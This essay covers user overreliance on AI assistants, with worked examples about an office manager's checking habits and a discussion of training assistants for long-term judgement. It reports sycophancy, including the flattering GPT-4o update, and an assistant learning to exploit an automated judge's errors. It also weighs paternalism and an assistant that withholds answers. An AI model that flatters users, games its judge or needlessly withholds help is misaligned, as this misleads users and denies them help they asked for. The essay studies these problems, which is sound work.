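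In a 1996 study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave some participants back a task that a machine had been doing. All participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while automation watched the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, some had to watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes. Others had to do so only if they had been missing too many failures. The rest left the gauges to the automation throughout.

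All the groups noticed few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that did ten minutes of manual work noticed significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before.

That is a large benefit from ten minutes of manual work, and it lasted after the manual work ended. The experiment shows that a period of manual work can restore attention. But it included only 90 minutes of flying, so it doesn't show that an hour a month would preserve a skill for years, which is the usual reason for telling people to work without an assistant now and then.

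Organisations can also rotate reviewers. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how many of an agent's changes one person reviews, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. They haven't tested these ideas either. Reviewers in their data approved more as they gained experience, so newcomers would probably be stricter, but we don't know whether they would be more accurate. They also wouldn't yet know where the agent tends to fail. If the roofing firm replaced Dorota every six months, nobody would stay long enough to learn that the tax needs redoing.

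A long run of approvals is also an unreliable sign that a reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If 95% of an agent's changes are good and a reviewer judges every one correctly, that reviewer will still approve 20 in a row about 36% of the time. If each such run prompted a second review, the second reviewer would spend many hours rechecking work that had been correctly approved.

### Noticing one's own reliance

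Users could also learn to recognise when they are leaning on an assistant. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose strategies for four moments:

- Before asking, users decide what role the assistant has, such as tool, adviser or brainstorming partner.
- During the conversation, they ask for the strongest counterargument.
- If they catch themselves rephrasing the same question, they stop or look for other possibilities.
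- Before acting, they make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and they wait a while if the stakes are high.

The researchers suggest turning these into if–then rules, such as "if this decision has real consequences, then I consult another source", but they don't test the rules. Such rules have worked elsewhere. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that if–then plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals.

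An if–then rule prompts a check in a specific situation, so users don't have to become suspicious at the right moment. They do have to recognise the situation. "If a lawyer is involved" is a much better cue than "if I'm relying on the assistant too much", since people who rely on it too much may feel that everything is going well. Even noticing a problem may not be enough. The researchers at NASA noticed reasons to distrust the AI and still kept most of its text.

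### Does friction burden the wrong people?

Designers call anything that slows users down *friction*, and people dislike it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. Participants in an experiment have to put up with a 30-second wait, but customers can switch it off or move to an assistant without one.

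Friction can also delay users who would have caught the mistake anyway. Buçinca and colleagues worried about a related unfairness, that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Among these people, agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Their evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than this suggests. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who picked the right ingredient to remove rose by 21 percentage points among those who enjoyed thinking and by 17 among the others, and both increases were significant. The people who enjoyed thinking did like the forcing versions less than the others did.

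Exempting experts from such designs would be risky. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how experts respond to bad advice from a product that seems credible, but it doesn't measure how often they would get such advice at work.

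Designers can best answer the complaint about friction by using it rarely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only where this would substantially improve the decision, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for friction at critical decision points. Suppose Dorota makes 173 requests a month and 13 of them are important. A 30-second wait before every answer would take up about 86 minutes of her month, compared with six and a half if it came only before the important answers. She would also be slower to start ignoring the wait, because she would see it only about three times a week, usually before an answer that mattered.

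Someone still has to identify those 13 requests. The assistant has the text of a letter but may have no information about what depends on it. It could select the requests it is uncertain about, as Buçinca and colleagues propose, but then its confident mistakes would get through without friction. Simple triggers that the user sets in advance, such as a lawyer's name or a sum above a certain limit, seem more promising. An assistant with a memory could also recognise when a kind of request is new to the user, who has had no chance to learn how often the assistant gets it wrong.

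### A plan for one office

Dorota uses her assistant for both trivial and serious work, so she needs different measures for different tasks. Suppose in a normal month she sends 160 routine letters and eight important ones, and settles five disputes. As before, one letter in 200 contains an error, and a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. An error in a routine letter wastes 60 minutes, and an error in an important one wastes 2,000. The times for disputes are guesses.

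| Work | What she does | Minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 160 routine letters | Glances at the names and amounts, and fully checks ten letters picked at random | 30 |
| Eight important letters | Looks up the interest rate and opens the contract every time | 24 |
| Four disputes | Writes down her own offer and her reasons before asking the assistant | 20 |
| One dispute | Settles it without the assistant | 20 |
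| All five disputes | Records the offer and how the dispute ended | 5 |

This takes 99 minutes a month. Checking all 168 letters would take 504, and it would do nothing for her judgement in disputes.

The routine letters need hardly any friction. Dorota checks ten at random each month in case the assistant has changed. The checks take 30 minutes and save only about two and a half on average by catching errors. But if an update raised the error rate from one letter in 200 to one in ten, they would have about a 57% chance of revealing an error in the first month and an 81% chance by the end of the second. She could then go back to checking every letter, which at that error rate would save her almost five hours a month.

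Important letters need a check every time, and each check takes three minutes and saves eight on average. After a long run of correct letters, the user won't feel any need to check, so she follows a rule that if a letter involves a lawyer or a large sum, she checks it. She doesn't use a pop-up for every letter, since she would soon click through it.

**The disputes** call for a decision. Before calling the customer, while she has time to think, she writes down her own offer so that she forms a view before the assistant can influence it. Then she asks the assistant for the best argument against her offer. Zhi and colleagues found less one-sided reasoning with late access, and she hopes for the same effect.

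**The dispute she settles alone** is less certain to work, because nobody has shown that one a month is enough to keep a skill. But it gives her some practice and reminds her how long the work takes without help. The record of offers will cover too few cases to prove much, but she and the owner can check it every few months for offers that now seem too generous.

Rotation is no use to a firm with one office manager, but the owner could plant errors. Twice a year, the owner could put last year's interest rate into a draft letter to a customer's lawyer, then hold the letter back. If Dorota misses the error, they will know her rule about lawyers has stopped working.

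## What would it take to train an assistant for the user's long-term judgement?

Dorota's plan for her office works only while she follows it. When a customer is waiting on the phone, she can skip writing down her own offer, and the assistant will still supply one. A developer could instead train the assistant to ask for her view first when that would help her in the long run.

To train an assistant for the user's long-term judgement, the developer needs a training signal that reflects how users are doing after weeks or months. Ratings of single replies don't measure this, and the alternatives are either expensive or hard to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against flattery. These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they aren't evidence that this behaviour protects users' judgement over time.

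### What a rating leaves out

Suppose Dorota asks what to offer a customer who disputes a bill, and sees two replies. One agrees that the customer is being difficult and gives her a figure. The other asks what she thinks is fair and mentions that the customer may have a point. If she rates them on the spot, she will probably prefer the first, since it saves her time and she can't yet know how the dispute will end. Training on many ratings like hers makes an assistant more likely to agree quickly.

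Something similar seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that its changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a company's account of one update, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

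Slow effects are harder still to capture. As a simplification, suppose that a rater who compares two replies scores each of them like this:

score = appeal of the reply + state of the user

Both replies go to the same person at the same moment, so the user's state cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. If a year with the assistant has left Dorota worse at settling disputes, she is equally worse at it whichever reply she reads, so we can't detect the loss by comparing the scores.

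A user who has grown used to instant answers may give a lower rating when the assistant asks her a question than she would have in her first week. The developer could then mistake a habit that the assistant helped to form for evidence of what users want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about social media, where a person may keep choosing one kind of content because of existing taste, earlier exposure, or both.

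### Asking for the rating later

A developer could save the reply until the dispute is over, then show it to Dorota again, along with what happened, and ask her to rate it. The developer would train the assistant on this later rating instead of her immediate one.

Waiting for later ratings might not change which version a developer picks, though. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions' lead in engagement ratings had shrunk by the twentieth session but not disappeared, so a developer using only those late ratings would still have picked warmth over coldness. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared around session 32. Over the whole month, people liked moderately warm versions best and reacted worse to the most intense ones.

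The more serious problem is that people can rate only what they notice, so a letter with an unnoticed error will still get top marks a month later. People who have stopped using the assistant may not give a rating.

A late rating of the assistant as a whole also can't show which replies helped. Dorota makes about 173 requests a month, and one rating at the end covers them all. The developer could instead compare two whole versions of the assistant, but a study would need roughly 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2, about as large as the affirming assistant's effect on social satisfaction. Each person would have to use the assistant for weeks, whereas a hired rater can compare two short replies in minutes.

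### Testing people without the assistant

Liu and colleagues, who ran the fractions experiments, compare assistants with mentors. A mentor who keeps solving a student's coding problems eventually realises that the student isn't learning, and starts to help differently. The researchers call current assistants "short-sighted collaborators" because these systems keep supplying complete answers. They want developers to build for people's long-term competence and doubt that surface-level changes will be enough. The researchers measured how well people performed without help, but didn't train a model to improve that performance.

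To use such a measure in development, a company could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an assistant for several weeks, then give them new tasks to do alone. It couldn't simply keep the version whose users did best alone. An assistant that refused every request would give people the most practice and might win. The company has to count both kinds of performance:

total = score with the assistant + *w* × score without it

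Suppose people score 85 while using a version of the assistant that answers at once, and 66 when they later work alone. With a version that asks for their own view first, they score 82 while using it and 72 when they later work alone. The version that asks first has the higher total if *w* is more than 0.5.

The right value of *w* depends on what the user wants to be able to do, so no experiment can determine it. Dorota might choose a value near zero for spelling and a high one for disputes. A company that trains one assistant for millions of people has to choose for all of them or find out what each wants.

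The test also covers only the skills its designers thought to include. If a company tested only arithmetic and trained its assistant to improve users' scores, the assistant could end up making people practise sums while still settling their arguments for them.

### Simulated users

Instead of waiting months, a developer can have a language model play the user, and might simulate a year of use in an afternoon. The developer gives the simulated user a background, a goal and a memory of earlier sessions, and lets it talk with the assistant. Another model then scores the conversation, for example on whether the assistant encouraged the user to think. Training adjusts the assistant to raise that score.

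Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use simulated users to evaluate assistants, though not to train them. They ran 48,540 conversations with ten models and had a language model judge the assistants' behaviour on 809 measures drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. The models did what experts wanted in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided what experts didn't want in 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3% respectively.

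That is a warning about how assistants behave, but it doesn't measure what happens to people. An assistant with a low score may also do no harm to someone who only wanted the letter written.

Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about half expected by chance. That may be good enough to rank models, but training on the judge's scores would be riskier. Training would reward the assistant for any response the judge scores highly, even when experts would disagree with the score, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of flattering the user.

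A simulated user also changes only in the ways that its designers or the underlying model allow. If simulated users stay alert when given hints, training will produce an assistant that gives hints, whether or not hints keep real people alert. Li and colleagues accept synthetic users for exploring how an assistant behaves over a long history, but say that simulated trust or dependence doesn't establish that real people would respond the same way. Simulated users are probably best used to discard bad designs cheaply before testing the better ones on volunteers.

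### What developers' rules ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its model to have. It asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage heavy engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

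Anthropic warns against the opposite mistake too. It doesn't treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

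OpenAI's updated Model Spec treats both seeking the user's immediate approval and paternalism as dangers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make.

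Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. If that is also true for reliance, it is a serious gap, because ordinary cases of reliance are hard. The assistant should obviously teach a user who asks for a lesson, but it is harder to know how to help Dorota, who has never told it whether she wants to stay good at settling disputes.

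OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models may not always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. It explains that training can lag behind the rules, teach something that conflicts with them, or fail to carry over to new situations. The current web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their makers' rules, cites the flattering GPT-4o update as a failure to follow OpenAI's own specification.

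OpenAI also reported that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones, though a small part of the improvement came from judging old models by newer rules. But its test evaluates what the model says in a small number of scenarios, so a model could pass every scenario even if its users checked its answers less each month.

Real conversations are better evidence than scenarios. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million of them for signs that Claude could undermine people's judgement, and reports that this potential appears to be increasing. But a conversation can't show how well the person would have decided alone, and the increase could also come from changes in who uses Claude or what they use it for.

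### Would users and companies want such an assistant?

Users might not choose an assistant trained for their long-term judgement. After short conversations, 54.6% of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the affirming assistant over a neutral one and a challenging one. A company that trained its assistant to ask more questions could lose customers to a competitor whose assistant just agrees.

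Competition may already be pushing in that direction. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that scores for relationship-seeking behaviour, assigned by a language model, rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The scores don't establish whether competition, training on users' approval or something else caused the rise.

People in the month-long experiment found warm and cold versions equally helpful, so developers can probably remove some of an assistant's charm, including its flattery, without making it less useful. But withholding direct answers would make it less useful, because they are often all that a user needs. Training for long-term judgement should therefore leave most replies alone and change the few where the user has a decision to make.

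The companies' incentives are a stronger objection. An office manager who has forgotten how to settle a dispute is unlikely to cancel her subscription, so a company can profit from the loss of skill it promises to prevent. In its March article, OpenAI pointed to a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the reasons they return to a trusted friend.

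These commitments are useful because critics can hold a company to them. But the company decides what counts as a benefit, and it holds most of the data that would show whether users are better off. Employers who buy assistants for their staff could also apply some pressure. The roofing firm's owner, for example, pays for both the subscription and any settlement that is too generous.

### Is it wrong to withhold an answer for someone's own good?

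An adult who asks for an answer and gets an exercise has reason to be annoyed. Dorota knows far more about her workload than the assistant does, and she may have sensibly decided not to practise anything today.

Anthropic's endorsement test partly answers this objection because it doesn't treat all reliance as bad. If Dorota thought it over, she would probably be happy to rely on the assistant for spelling for the rest of her life, but she might be less happy to find that she could no longer tell a fair settlement from an unfair one.

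In practice, though, the assistant has to guess what the user would endorse. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users would, on reflection, want to practise a skill, and that the assistant guesses correctly for 80% of those who would and 80% of those who wouldn't. It then gives hints to 24 users who would want them and 14 who wouldn't. More than a third of the users who get hints would have good grounds to complain, and six others would miss out on practice they would have wanted.

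Reliance can also change what users conclude on reflection. After five years, Dorota may say that she doesn't need to settle disputes alone, partly because she no longer believes she could. The developer could give more weight to what she wanted in her first month, but she knew much less then about what the assistant could do well.

OpenAI's rule about the angry email avoids some of this difficulty because the assistant doesn't withhold anything. It could give Dorota a figure and mention that she used to work out her own offers, in case she wants to try the next one herself. She may ignore the remark, and she will if the assistant repeats it every time.

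Another answer is to let users choose. Dorota could switch on a setting that makes the assistant ask for her offer before suggesting one, but only for disputes. The assistant would no longer have to guess, and she would have agreed to the delay in advance. The framework that OpenAI described in March would allow this, since users can override many of the model's defaults. They have to override some defaults, such as truthfulness, explicitly, so that the change stays visible.

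But people can also choose badly. OpenAI made avoiding sycophancy a default, so a user could override it and ask for flattery. Those who defer most may be the least likely to turn on a setting that makes them think. Dorota could turn hers off while a customer is on the phone and forget to turn it back on. If turning it off took effect only the next day, she would be less likely to do it on impulse, but she would sometimes be stuck with a question she had no time to answer. Users who never open the settings would get whatever default the developer chose.

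### When every answer is reasonable

If Dorota checked 2% fewer letters each week than the week before, she would hardly notice the change. After a year she would be checking about 35% as many as at the start. No single reply would have caused this, and a reviewer who read every reply might find nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues argue that social media has had this problem for years. Every post in a feed can pass a platform's checks while the feed as a whole shows someone a very narrow range of views. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story in terms the person already accepts.

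The social-media side of the comparison has some evidence behind it. In a 2021 study that Li and colleagues cite, people whose expressions of moral outrage got positive feedback were more likely to express outrage later. Another study found that social-media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some teenagers and worse in others, so an average can hide those who are doing badly. Neither finding shows that assistants do harm. Li and colleagues present the comparison as a guide to what to measure and report no new data.

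An assistant could also make a bad trend stronger than a feed would, because it can write a new argument to fit the user's latest objection, while a feed mostly selects from existing posts. The trend could also be harder to spot, because often only the user and the company can see a chat, while many people can inspect a public post.

Li and colleagues rightly consider responsibility shared, because users make choices and platforms influence the options and feedback they get. But shared responsibility can easily end with nobody doing anything, so it seems more useful to ask who can see a trend and who can change it. Dorota can't easily see her own trend. The developer could detect it by studying many users, and only the developer can change how the assistant is trained. Dorota knows which letters are going to a lawyer, so she is still responsible for checking those, and the firm's owner is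 responsible for giving her time to do it.

Li and colleagues want companies to report which patterns of use they tested, on whom, with which memory settings and for how long. They would ask for much more evidence about a permanent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task. This is also their response to the complaint that long studies delay useful products. They also want users to be able to report a harmful series of conversations without identifying one offending sentence.

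Looking for trends in everyone's habits requires a company to keep a great deal of sensitive history. Li and colleagues warn against using safety as an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent and limited retention. They also warn that interventions can backfire, citing a study in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased political polarisation. A company could find out whether people like Dorota check less after a year without monitoring all its customers. It could recruit volunteers, randomly give them different versions of the assistant, and plant a few wrong interest rates in the first month and again in the twelfth.
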